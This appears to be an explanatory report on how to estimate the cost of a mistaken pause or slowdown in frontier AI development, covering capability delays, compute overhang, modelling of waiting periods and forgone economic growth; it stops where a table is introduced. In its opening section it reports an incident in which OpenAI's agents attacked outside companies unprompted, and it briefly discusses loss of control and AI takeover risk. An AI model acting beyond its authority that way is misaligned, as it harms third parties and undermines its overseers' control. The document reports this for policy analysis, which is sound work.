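# Estimating the cost of a mistaken pause on frontier AI development

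## What a mistaken pause is and what an estimate of its cost must specify

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the training and research that produce their successors. Since 2023, researchers and company heads have argued over whether to halt or slow that work when signs of danger appear. A mistaken pause is a halt or slowdown that a government or company orders because of a danger that would not have materialised if development had continued. Its costs include the delay of better models and of whatever people would have produced or cured with them. Some patients die before those cures arrive, and a country that was ahead of its rivals may lose some of its lead.

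A pause is mistaken if it stopped something harmless, even if any sensible regulator would have ordered it on the evidence available. Nobody is likely to know with much confidence that a pause was mistaken. If development resumes after a year and goes well, the danger may never have existed, or a year of safety work may have removed it, and the two cases look the same from outside. An estimator therefore assumes that the alarm was false and works out what was lost relative to the no-pause path, which is the course that capabilities, output and health would have taken without the pause.

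### From a six-month letter to a six-week delay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. The pause would not have covered other AI research or systems already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains that he now supports slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies without being asked to. OpenAI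 paused its own model training after that incident, according to remarks by its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, came out the same month. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, but not to pause, because competition keeps each company and country from slowing alone. In his September essay, Amodei proposed "pacing", by which he means continuing training while giving developers time to align and safeguard their models. He put the useful gain at an extra year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law with a speed limit on AI that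 improves AI. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No safety or security incident prompted the delay, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a much longer delay. In its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Proposals thus range from weeks to a decade, but few estimates exist of what any of them would forfeit. In a discussion forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked how much of AI's benefit a pause loses per unit of time, and reported having seen no great analysis of the question.

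### Training, research and deployment

Anthropic has recently delayed or restricted each of the activities that a pause can stop. Constantin reports that the company has delayed a training run and held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it also will not use that model in research on later ones. A stronger version of each measure would mean giving up something different.

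A halt to training prevents companies from producing stronger models, but customers can still use existing models, and researchers can still find better methods to use once training restarts. This continued research is one reason a training delay can matter less than its length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that Anthropic's six-week delay will set dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days.

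A halt to AI research also delays the discovery of better methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training while preserving access to current, safe applications. The paper argues for restricting research because better algorithms can make up for limits on hardware. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth around two years of progress on its own. An estimate of the cost of a research halt must include the chance that it delays a discovery of that size.

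By contrast, the loss from a halt to deployment falls at once, on customers who had been using the models or were about to. For example, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026, as the commentator Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI*. But such an order does not by itself stop a company from training the next model, so it may hardly change the later path of capabilities.

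An estimate must also specify what happens to the compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI) that a pause frees. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model of a lab that at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Gan considers two kinds of pause, both of which stop capability research. In one, the lab uses all its compute to serve customers. The monthly value of its services immediately rises by a factor of √(100/45), or about 1.49, because Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of the compute behind it. Customers are better off at first, and start to lose only when they go without models they would otherwise have had. In the other, the lab moves the freed compute into safety research, and the share that serves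 customers stays at 45 percent.

### Two ways for an alarm to be false

Much of the current worry is about a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. A takeoff might end with people losing control of the resulting AI. An alarm about a takeoff can be false either because no takeoff was under way or because one was under way but would have gone well.

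If AI was never accelerating its own development, the pause delayed an ordinary, if fast-moving, technology. The next models would have been better assistants and programmers, and the forgone benefits would resemble those of other good software. If the takeoff was real and benign, the forgone benefits were much larger. In his September essay, Amodei says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly raise economic growth. The evidence does not settle which case is more likely. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but finds it less clear how much that will accelerate capabilities or how severe the risks are.

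The two cases are so far apart that their average is close to neither. As an invented example, suppose a year of delay costs $300 billion if AI progress would have been ordinary and $30 trillion if there would have been a benign takeoff. If the takeoff had a one-in-ten chance given that the alarm was false, the average cost is $3.27 trillion. That is about eleven times too high for ordinary progress and nine times too low for a takeoff. The average may be the right input for a decision, but it is misleading as a description of what a mistaken pause costs unless it is reported with both figures and the probability of a takeoff.

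Stating the case also exposes a common inconsistency. Critics who think self-improving AI is a fantasy cannot count the diseases it would have cured as a cost of the pause. Advocates who want a pause because they think takeoff is imminent likewise cannot treat its cost as that of a late software release. The effect of some rules also depends on the case. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, and notes that this slows progress more in worlds where takeoff is fast. By the group's reasoning, sceptics about takeoff might accept this rule because it would have less effect in the world they expect.

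The estimator must also adjust forecasts of benefits that depend on AI being safe. Let *B* be the yearly benefit if things go well and *p* the chance of a catastrophe that wipes the benefit out. A forecast that averages over both outcomes gives (1 − *p*) × *B*. But in a false alarm, by definition, the catastrophe was not coming, so the pause delayed all of *B*. If *p* is 20 percent, the estimator has to raise the average forecast by a quarter. If *p* is 75 percent, the chance of AI takeover that the AI Futures Project uses in a worked example of a full-speed takeoff, the estimator has to multiply the average forecast by four. The gap between *B* and the average forecast is wider if the catastrophe does harm beyond wiping out the benefit.

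Someone deciding whether to pause will later multiply the cost of a false alarm by the chance that the alarm is false, (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that it is correct. The cost estimate should leave this factor out so that it is applied only once. The average forecast already includes it, so an estimator who starts from that forecast and multiplies by (1 − *p*) again would count a sixteenth of the benefit instead of a quarter when *p* is 75 percent.

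### The accounting

With the case fixed, the cost breaks down as follows:

> Gross cost = (benefits per year × capability delay) + losses never recovered + costs of stopping and restarting + strategic loss
>
> Net cost = gross cost − what the pause yields

Capability delay is how much later a given level of AI capability arrives because of the pause. The first term should use this delay, which can be shorter or longer than the pause's official length. Multiplying it by benefits per year can give the right loss even when benefits grow gradually. Suppose benefits climb for some years and then level off at $500 billion a year, and a pause delays the whole climb by nine months. By any date well after the levelling-off, the world has lost nine months of benefits at the full rate, or $375 billion, however steep or gentle the climb. So "benefits per year" means what the delayed models are worth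 each year once people have put them to full use, which may be far more than they would have earned during the pause itself. If benefits never level off, the loss keeps growing with the period under study, and the estimate needs a cut-off date or a discount rate to be finite.

The second term covers losses that resuming development cannot reverse. Deaths are the clearest example, because a treatment that arrives a year late cannot help a patient who died during that year. Deaths are also the easiest item to count twice. If the yearly benefit already includes a money value for longer lives, those deaths must be left out here. Stopping and restarting also has costs, such as idle chips and teams that disperse. Strategic loss is the harm that follows if a rival state gains ground.

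A mistaken pause may still have benefits, such as better security or safety methods that prove useful and extra capacity to serve users from compute that would have gone into research. These benefits do not include averting a catastrophe, because in a false alarm there was none to avert.

In the invented example, add to the $375 billion another $40 billion for losses never recovered, $15 billion for restarting and $70 billion for strategic loss. The gross cost is then $500 billion. If the pause yields $100 billion in benefits, the net cost is $400 billion. These totals look more precise than they are, because a lost lead has no market price and the $70 billion would be a guess. An estimate doesn't have to put every effect in dollars. Gan reports the value of services to customers and the risk of catastrophe separately and never converts one into the other.

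### Putting time, lives and future people on one scale

Most attempts to estimate a single total rely on a few conventions from economics. One is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less than earlier ones. At 3 percent, a $100 benefit counts as $74 today if it arrives in ten years and $23 if it arrives in fifty. Delaying an entire stream of benefits by one year at that rate cuts its present value by 2.9 percent, so a stream worth $10 trillion today loses about $291 billion.

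To value deaths, economists often use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk by one in 100,000, the VSL is $10 million. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) instead count years of life, each weighted by how good the person's health or life is in that year, so ten years at a weight of 0.8 make eight QALYs. The choice affects the estimate because a single VSL gives deaths at 25 and 85 the same weight, while QALYs give the death at 25 several times more.

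Neither measure determines whose lives to count. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count. On an impersonal view, the welfare of all possible future people counts, including those whose existence depends on our choice. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even an ideal pause delays whatever unique benefits safe AI would bring, and the resulting loss depends heavily on which people are counted. For people now alive, it is the ordinary risk of dying while they wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only them, concludes that a slowdown should last a few years at most. If future generations also count, the loss includes the risk that civilisation meets some other disaster before safe AI can protect it. Carlsmith puts that risk at roughly 0.1 percent a year, so the expected loss from each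 year of delay is a small fraction of a total that may be enormous.

### What an estimator writes down first

An estimate must first specify who pauses. If one company pauses, its customers can often switch to a competitor, so the world loses little even if the company loses a lot. Customers don't have that option if every frontier company pauses. Anthropic has said that a global pause would hold only if all the leading labs took part and credibly showed that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. An estimate for a global pause is almost no help in working out the cost of one company pausing alone.

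An estimate must define what the pause stops precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a given training run or experiment is allowed. "Dangerous research" is too vague, but "models larger than GPT-4" came close to being precise enough in 2023.

An estimate must also specify the pause's length, which is difficult because many pauses have conditions attached instead of an end date. Anthropic will extend its six-week pause if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Carlsmith expects sensible restraint to look more like a series of checks, one at each new level of capability, than a single stop. A mistaken pause should be measured by the time until someone discovers the mistake and acts on it, so a regulator with good tests causes smaller losses than one who waits for a general consensus that AI is safe.

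An estimate must specify what continues during the pause, which is probably the item estimators are most tempted to skip. Charlie_Guthmann lists modest further tuning of existing models, better software around them, new ways of organising companies, and more efficient data centres as things that could continue while frontier training stops. These would yield gains without a new frontier model, so the estimate should not count those gains as lost. Carlsmith makes the same exclusion with the word "unique". If narrower AI tools could deliver a cure on the same date, the pause did not delay it, though he doubts that such tools can replace as much as their advocates hope.

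An estimate must also specify the period it covers. In one of Gan's policies, the lab does safety research first and retraces its normal development path later, with every spare chip going to safety. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of their services if the loss is measured over five years, and all of it if the loss is measured over two.

Last, an estimate must specify whose losses count. The same pause gives different totals for shareholders, the citizens of the pausing country, everyone now alive, and everyone who might ever live. The strategic term is the most sensitive to this choice. When a lead passes from one country to another, the first country loses and the second gains, so a worldwide estimate cannot reuse the figure from a national one. It needs a separate argument that the world as a whole is worse off with the second country ahead.

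## From the length of a pause to the delay it causes

The first term of the gross cost is yearly benefits multiplied by the capability delay, and the length of a pause is a poor predictor of that delay. In recent modelling, a six-week pause delays capabilities by two or three days, while a 60-day waiting period delays them by about four months. Most of the difference comes from what researchers can keep doing in the meantime and how fast their compute grows.

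### Delays in the AI Futures Project's model

Lifland reports delays to two milestones. The Superhuman AI Researcher is as good as the best humans at AI research and therefore fully automates it, while Top-Expert-Dominating AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland projects that this would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about 2 months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept up its own 14-day version throughout takeoff, the delays would be about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. The company's six-week delay to pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model understates this effect a little. All of these figures are medians with large uncertainty.

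The six-week delay matters so little because it stops only pretraining, and only once, while research continues. When pretraining starts in January, it can use methods developed since November, so the company gets back much of the lost time. Partly for this reason, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a forum post, favors restricting the use of new models rather than their training. Delaying training leaves an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods that can all go into the next run.

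A waiting period slows research and applies to every new model, but it delays takeoff by less than the sum of the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14-day wait as far too short, and supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would add up to a delay of 84 days if research stopped during each one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. Their results fit Lifland's, but both come from the same model, so the agreement helps check the calculation but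 adds no evidence about how a real takeoff would go.

The delay can still exceed a single wait, as it does when 60 days become 126. An older model slows research more when models are improving quickly, and the lost time then postpones the better models that would have sped up the next stage. In the scenario from Gan's economic model of a lab, introduced in the previous section, the AI at the end of takeoff does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start, given the same compute. Three months into takeoff, a lab that had to use a three-month-old model would do research about 9 percent more slowly. At the end of takeoff, when capability has covered half its total range in the previous three months, the same rule would slow research by about 69 percent. Both figures take capabilities from the full-speed path. A lab under the rule would improve more slowly, so the gap between its old and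 new models would be smaller.

Longer lags on research models do not cause proportionally longer delays. Gan finds that a 21-month lag delays milestones by at most 12 months. Once the permitted models date from the slow early part of takeoff or before it, a longer lag hardly weakens them.

Regulators could also limit the compute that goes into research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example company, that research takes 64 percent of compute before any limit. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) write that a cap slows progress immediately, while a lag on research models has longer-term benefits. The two also differ in cost, because a cap postpones the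 modest improvements that customers would have had within months, while a lag barely delays most of those but postpones the strongest models.

The waiting-period figures are hard to apply to a real rule because Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland calls this generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could use many small improvements without waiting.

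The figures also depend on how quickly AI would progress without a pause. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant that changes how quickly AI learns whether a result that scores well in experiments has real value. The variant puts Top-Expert-Dominating AI in June 2027 with fast learning, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July, and in February 2029 with slow learning. If models improve that slowly, a 60-day-old model is a better substitute for a new one, so the same wait holds research back less at any given moment.

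### Catching up after a full halt

Gan's model covers a stronger measure, a complete halt to capability research, and is simple enough to work through by hand. It starts with half of all compute going to capability research, as described earlier. Total compute doubles every six months, whatever the regulator does. Research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for it. Compute quadruples each year, so this growth alone doubles research speed each year.

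Better models speed research up further, but the speedup at a given level of capability is the same whether the lab reaches that level early or late. Moving from any level to the next therefore takes the same amount of compute-driven research effort with or without a pause.

One unit is the effort a lab at full speed puts in over its first 12 months. After *t* months, the lab has put in 2^(*t*/12) − 1 units. Takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, so it requires 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83 units.

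Now suppose the lab halts for the first 12 months. It forgoes one unit of effort. When it resumes, it has four times its original compute and works twice as fast as it would have at the start. It finishes when it has made up the missing unit:

> 2^(*t*/12) = 2^(18/12) + 1 = 3.83, so *t* ≈ 23.2 months

Takeoff ends 5.2 months late, less than half the length of the halt. Earlier milestones are delayed more, as the table shows, because the lab has had less time to catch up by then.

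| Share of the takeoff's capability range covered | Date at full speed | Date after a 12-month halt | Delay, to the nearest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first step | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 |
| One tenth | Month 6.0 | Month 15.3 | 9 |
| Half | Month 15.1 | Month 21.1 | 6 |
| All | Month 18 | Month 23.2 | 5 |

The first and last rows agree with Gan's results. Gan finds that the lab reaches the milestone just above the paused level the full 12 months late, then crosses every later level faster than it would have at full speed, and reaches the last milestone 5.2 months late. The middle rows follow from the same equations.

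A single pause delays different capabilities by different amounts, so a cost estimate has to use, for each benefit, the delay of the model that benefit depends on. A better coding assistant that depends on the first new model comes a year late, while a cure that needs Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes about five months late. Multiplying the yearly value of that cure by the 12 months of the halt would overstate the loss by a factor of 2.3.

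The 5.2-month figure is sensitive to the scenario. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Compute growth is just as uncertain. Gan uses a factor of 4 a year, while ronbodkin puts the AI Futures model's growth at about 180 percent a year, or a factor of 2.8. Changing one value at a time in Gan's equations gives these delays at the last milestone.

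| Change to the scenario | Delay at the end of takeoff after a 12-month halt |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 months |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 2.0 months |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 9 months | 8.1 months |
| Compute grows 2.8-fold a year | 6.3 months |
| The halt begins in month 10 | 8.5 months |
| Compute stands still during the halt | 12 months |

A lab has time to catch up after a halt if the takeoff is long, but little if the halt comes late, even though it then resumes with the most compute. By these equations, a six-week halt to all capability research at the start of takeoff would delay its end by about 15 days. Lifland projects a delay of 2 to 3 days from a six-week pause in pretraining alone. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in many other ways, but the research that continues during Lifland's pause plausibly accounts for most of the gap.

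A lab with the compute to catch up may choose not to, or a regulator may not let it. Because compute quadruples in a year, an eighth of the lab's compute after a 12-month halt equals half of its compute before. A lab that resumes by putting an eighth of its compute into capability research therefore reaches every milestone on its original path 12 months late, and has compute left over for safety or customers. Gan calls this a replay. The same 12-month halt can end takeoff 5 months late or 12 months late, depending on what the lab does afterwards. If everyone knows that the alarm was false, the lab has good reason to hurry. If the regulator is still unsure, a replay is more likely, and the estimate should use the longer delay.

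### What customers lose in Gan's scenario

Gan calculates how much customers lose under policies where a lab first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows its original path. These policies are meant to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any milestone by more than a year. The square-root rule for the value of services now applies to compute multiplied by model quality, which rises tenfold over the takeoff.

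Under the policy that reduces customer value least, the lab spends 7.5 months on safety alone. It then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers until takeoff ends. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the value they would have received over five years, and about half of what they would have received over two. Under the strictest policy, the lab pauses for a full year before the replay and gives all spare compute to safety during the replay. Customers therefore get nothing until month 30, and lose 13 percent of the five-year value and all of the two-year value.

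The percentages differ between horizons because services grow quickly. At full speed, five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as two years. A loss of 4.1 percent over five years therefore equals 56 percent of two-year value, and 52 of those 56 points fall within the first two years. Customers lose little more after that, while the total value of services keeps growing. A reader who sees only "4.1 percent" could miss that customers went without any service for more than seven months.

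These results suit a false alarm in one respect. Gan counts services at full value, without reducing them by the chance that a catastrophe would have ended them, so an estimator doesn't have to undo that reduction. But Gan says plainly that the results are not estimates. The 18-month takeoff, the risk of catastrophe and the year of permitted delay are judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan chose other inputs, such as the square roots and the tenfold gain in quality, for illustration. With a 36-month takeoff, the cost of the cheapest policy rises only to 6.1 percent of five-year value, but the cost of the strictest jumps to 43 percent because customers wait until month 48 of the 60.

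A safety order can also impose a cost without delaying capabilities. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares two sources of extra compute for safety research. If the lab takes it from capability research, later models arrive late. If the lab takes it from customers, capabilities arrive on schedule, but customers have less compute to use in the meantime. An estimator who counted only delays would put the cost of taking compute from customers at zero.

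### Compute overhang

The catch-up in Gan's model comes from compute overhang, the computing capacity that builds up during a pause and allows faster progress once it ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, limits on training compute lead to rapid progress later only if the limits end suddenly or companies find a way round them, and only if progress can return most of the way to where it would have been. Gan's halt meets the first condition by assumption, and growing compute lets the lab recover much of the lost progress.

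People usually raise overhang as an argument against pausing. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused for capabilities under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves. If the alarm was false, this catch-up mostly lowers the cost of the pause, because the benefits arrive sooner. But development that was safe at its original pace may become dangerous at the higher speed that follows a pause. Gan finds that an early pause lowers risk even when safety research achieves nothing, but this result depends on assuming that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to speed. If danger rises faster than that, the catch-up adds risk, which is a cost of the pause even though the alarm was false.

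A government that worries about such a surge might lift its limits gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends limits that can vary in severity, such as caps that rise over time, rather than an absolute pause. Lifting limits gradually allows less catch-up, so the delay falls between the 5 months of a lab in a hurry and the 12 months of a replay.

Customers may also slow the catch-up. If a lab has used all its compute to serve them during the pause, it must take back more than half when research resumes. By Gan's square-root rule, that lowers the value of the services customers receive by a third. Companies that had built products on the extra capacity would object, and some would have contracts for it. The lab might then restart research with a smaller share of its compute than before the pause.

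### Progress that continues during a pause

Few pauses would stop everything that makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would require companies to spend all their compute on running models for outside customers, which rules out frontier training. The project expects that engineers would still find ways to run the models more efficiently, and it warns that companies might generate data in advance to use once training resumes. Efficiency gains would help customers immediately and let the same chips do more later. Stockpiled data could let companies finish the next model sooner after the pause, which would shorten the capability delay.

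Other gains come from getting more out of existing models. Besides the better software and working methods mentioned earlier, Charlie_Guthmann imagines teams tuning a frontier model whose weights anyone can download, using perhaps a hundredth of its original training compute each year. If tuning and better software let an old model do a job that would otherwise need a new one, that job is delayed for less time than the new model is. These improvements don't shorten the delay for jobs the old model still can't do.

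Companies would also have adopted AI without the pause, so an estimator can credit the pause only with the extra adoption it allowed. Suppose a hospital needs two years to reorganise its work around AI, and uses a pause to do so with the models it has. When a stronger model arrives five months late, the hospital can start using it within weeks if it fits the same systems, and may get the benefit only a month or two later than it would have without the pause. If the stronger model requires a different reorganisation, the hospital has gained no time and the benefit arrives the full five months late.

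### Chips, staff and restarting

Gan, the AI Futures Project and ronbodkin all assume that compute keeps growing on schedule whatever happens to research. ronbodkin considers this reasonable over about two years unless there is a market crash. But a government order to halt frontier AI might cause investors to invest less.

Epoch AI, a research group, expects investors to expand computing capacity in steps, releasing products to see what they earn before deciding whether to invest more. During a pause, investors would have no new frontier products to judge by, but revenue from existing models should keep some of the investment going. Epoch AI also finds that projects using more compute take longer to go from start to product release. If investors cancel data centres during a pause, the resulting shortage of computing capacity may therefore appear after the pause has ended.

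Suppose compute stops growing during the 12-month pause and for another six months while builders restart their projects. The lab resumes research in month 12 with only its original compute, and compute starts growing again in month 18. By Gan's equations, takeoff then ends 15.7 months late. That delay is longer than the pause itself and about three times the 5.2-month delay if chips keep arriving.

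The loss could be larger if AI is not speeding up its own development. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study how the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete depends on compute. Their model assumes that investment in compute also helps researchers discover better algorithms, and that software cannot enter a runaway cycle of self-improvement. Slower investment therefore slows capability growth by reducing both the supply of chips and the discovery of new algorithms. An estimator who assumes ordinary progress has more reason to worry about halted investment than one who assumes that AI can do most of the research itself.

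Dispersed teams are a smaller problem by the same arithmetic. If researchers leave during the halt and the lab works a fifth more slowly for its first six months back, takeoff ends 6.0 months late instead of 5.2. The one-fifth figure is invented, and a lab that lost the few people who understood its training methods might slow down much more. The delay might also be shorter, since researchers who move to other companies often take what they know with them, and AI that can do research makes the lab less dependent on its staff.

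### A pause that never ends

The largest possible delay comes from a temporary pause that becomes permanent. Some campaigners want a very long pause from the start. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Bostrom argues that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

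A mistaken pause is at particular risk of lasting because it can cut off the evidence that would expose the mistake. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes the related point that pausing too early prevents people from learning when the critical period will come. While training stronger models is banned, nobody can show that one would have been safe. An order that lapses on a fixed date avoids this problem because someone has to make a new case for extending it, but an order that lasts until developers prove their models safe could continue for as long as they can't.

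A pause in one country has a natural limit, because a rival that keeps going will eventually catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take about a year if the United States halted, and expects that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. An international agreement removes the pressure to resume, and the group thinks one could last for years and potentially decades. A global pause should therefore be more likely than a national one to become permanent.

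A small chance of a very long delay can account for most of the expected delay. Suppose a 12-month halt has a 95 percent chance of ending on time, which delays the last milestone by 5.2 months (0.43 years), and a 5 percent chance of delaying that milestone by fifty years. The expected delay is 0.95 × 0.43 + 0.05 × 50, or 2.9 years, and 2.5 of those years come from the 5 percent chance. Discounting at 3 percent a year reduces the fifty years of lost benefits to the equivalent of about 26, which lowers the expected loss to 1.7 years of benefits, still about four times the loss from a pause that ends on time. Since the 5 percent is a guess, an estimator should report the loss from a pause that ends on time separately from the loss if it doesn't.

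## Economic growth forgone

The output lost to a pause depends partly on how long the pause delays better AI, but more on how AI affects growth. A delayed economy eventually catches up if AI provides only a one-time increase in the level of output, but it never catches up if AI permanently raises the growth rate.

### Pricing a one-year delay

Let *Y* be yearly output when the delay begins, *g* the growth rate without AI, *d* what AI adds to that rate, and *r* the discount rate. Without a pause, output grows at *g* + *d* from the start. If a pause delays AI's contribution by a year, output grows at *g* for that year and at *g* + *d* afterwards. Nothing later makes up for the missing growth, so output in every following year is lower by a fraction of about *d*.

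Growth raises the no-pause output of year *t* and discounting lowers its value today, which comes to *Y* × e^(−(*r* − *g* − *d*)*t*). Adding up a fraction *d* of that over all future years gives:

> Loss from a one-year delay ≈ *d* × *Y* / (*r* − *g* − *d*)

This example assumes a discount rate of 5 percent and growth without AI of 2 percent. If AI adds 0.1 points to growth, the loss is 0.001 / 0.029, or about 3 percent of a year's output. If AI adds 1 point, the loss is 0.01 / 0.02, or half a year's output. At 3 points the denominator reaches zero and the loss has no limit, because the lost output grows as fast as discounting shrinks it.

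The formula overstates the loss by about 1.5 percent in these examples because the gap takes the first year to open. For shorter delays, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month halt makes takeoff end 5.2 months, or 0.43 years, late. If a permanent 1-point boost depends on the AI at the end of takeoff, the loss is 0.43 × 0.5, or 0.22 of a year's output. That output already includes the AI services that customers go without, so adding Gan's service losses would count them twice.

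If the 1-point boost lasts only ten years, it leaves output 10.5 percent higher than it would have been without AI. A one-year pause makes the boost start and end a year later but does not change the final gain. The delayed economy is about 1 percent behind for ten years and then catches up. The loss is about 9 percent of a year's output, less than a fifth of the loss when the boost is permanent. An observer with ten years of growth figures could not tell whether the boost was temporary or permanent.

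### The trillion-dollar tenth of a point

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy estimates the value of raising growth in US income per person from 2 percent to 2.1 percent for one year, after which it drops back. Output per person is about $90,000, so the extra 0.1 percent is worth $90 per person a year. For 340 million people, that is $30.6 billion a year, or $765 billion over the 25 years that the average American has left to work.

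Clancy then assumes that medical progress speeds up by the same proportion, which adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, to life expectancy. At $282,000 per year of life, the lowest value in the US health department's range, this is worth $1,410 per person, or $479 billion overall, and brings the total to $1.24 trillion.

The arithmetic is correct, and its shortcuts roughly cancel out. Clancy doesn't discount the $90, which raises the estimate, but he also holds it fixed while the economy grows and stops counting after 25 years, which lowers it. If the extra 0.1 percent grows with the economy forever and is discounted at 5 percent, the income part alone is worth $30.6 billion / 0.03, or $1.02 trillion. Clancy's fuller model, which includes discounting and people not yet born, also gives $1.2 trillion for income and health together.

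Clancy's $765 billion figure applies to a pause only if AI's boost to growth is permanent. In that case, a year's delay means the country loses 0.1 points of growth for one year and never recovers it, which is Clancy's example in reverse. But if a new model would have raised output by 0.1 percent once, and it arrives a year late, the country loses one year of that gain, which is $30.6 billion of income, or one twenty-fifth of Clancy's figure.

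### What forecasters expect AI to add

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated, task by task, that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which reviews such forecasts, reports that most of the tasks exposed to AI at the time were of low value, or AI could not yet do them reliably, or both. If a boost of that size lasts ten years, a one-year delay costs 0.6% of a year's output, or about $180 billion for the United States.

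The same review covers two forecasts from 2025. In one, which uses the Wharton Budget Model, AI raises output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Those gains nearly level off, so a year's delay would lose only about 2 percent of a year's output. In the other, the OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it.

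Estimates based on tasks that AI could already do are a poor guide to the cost of pausing frontier AI, because companies could still get most of the gains from those tasks during a pause, and the estimates leave out the stronger models that a pause would delay. Aghion and Bunel (2024), for example, started from the tasks that GPT-4 could perform and estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth. They also expect the gains to fade unless AI automates the production of ideas, which supports using the ten-year version of the calculation for AI that does not.

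Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong records and members of the public how fast they expected the economy to grow. The median answer in every group was 2.5 percent a year, compared with official and private baselines of about 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. Economists expected growth to reach 3.5 percent by 2050, and the experts as a whole about 4 percent, in a "rapid" scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The survey closed in February 2026, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, so it predates most of that year's models.

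*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, gives higher figures. In its model, AI speeds up or takes over a growing share of cognitive tasks, and companies build more capital to perform the automated tasks. US growth in 2030 is 2.0 percent without AI, 2.4 percent in a modest scenario, 5.4 percent in a substantial one and 15.4 percent in an extreme one. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios.

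The table shows the loss from a one-year delay under each of these forecasts, measured in years of current output. It assumes the same 5 percent discount rate and 2 percent growth without AI.

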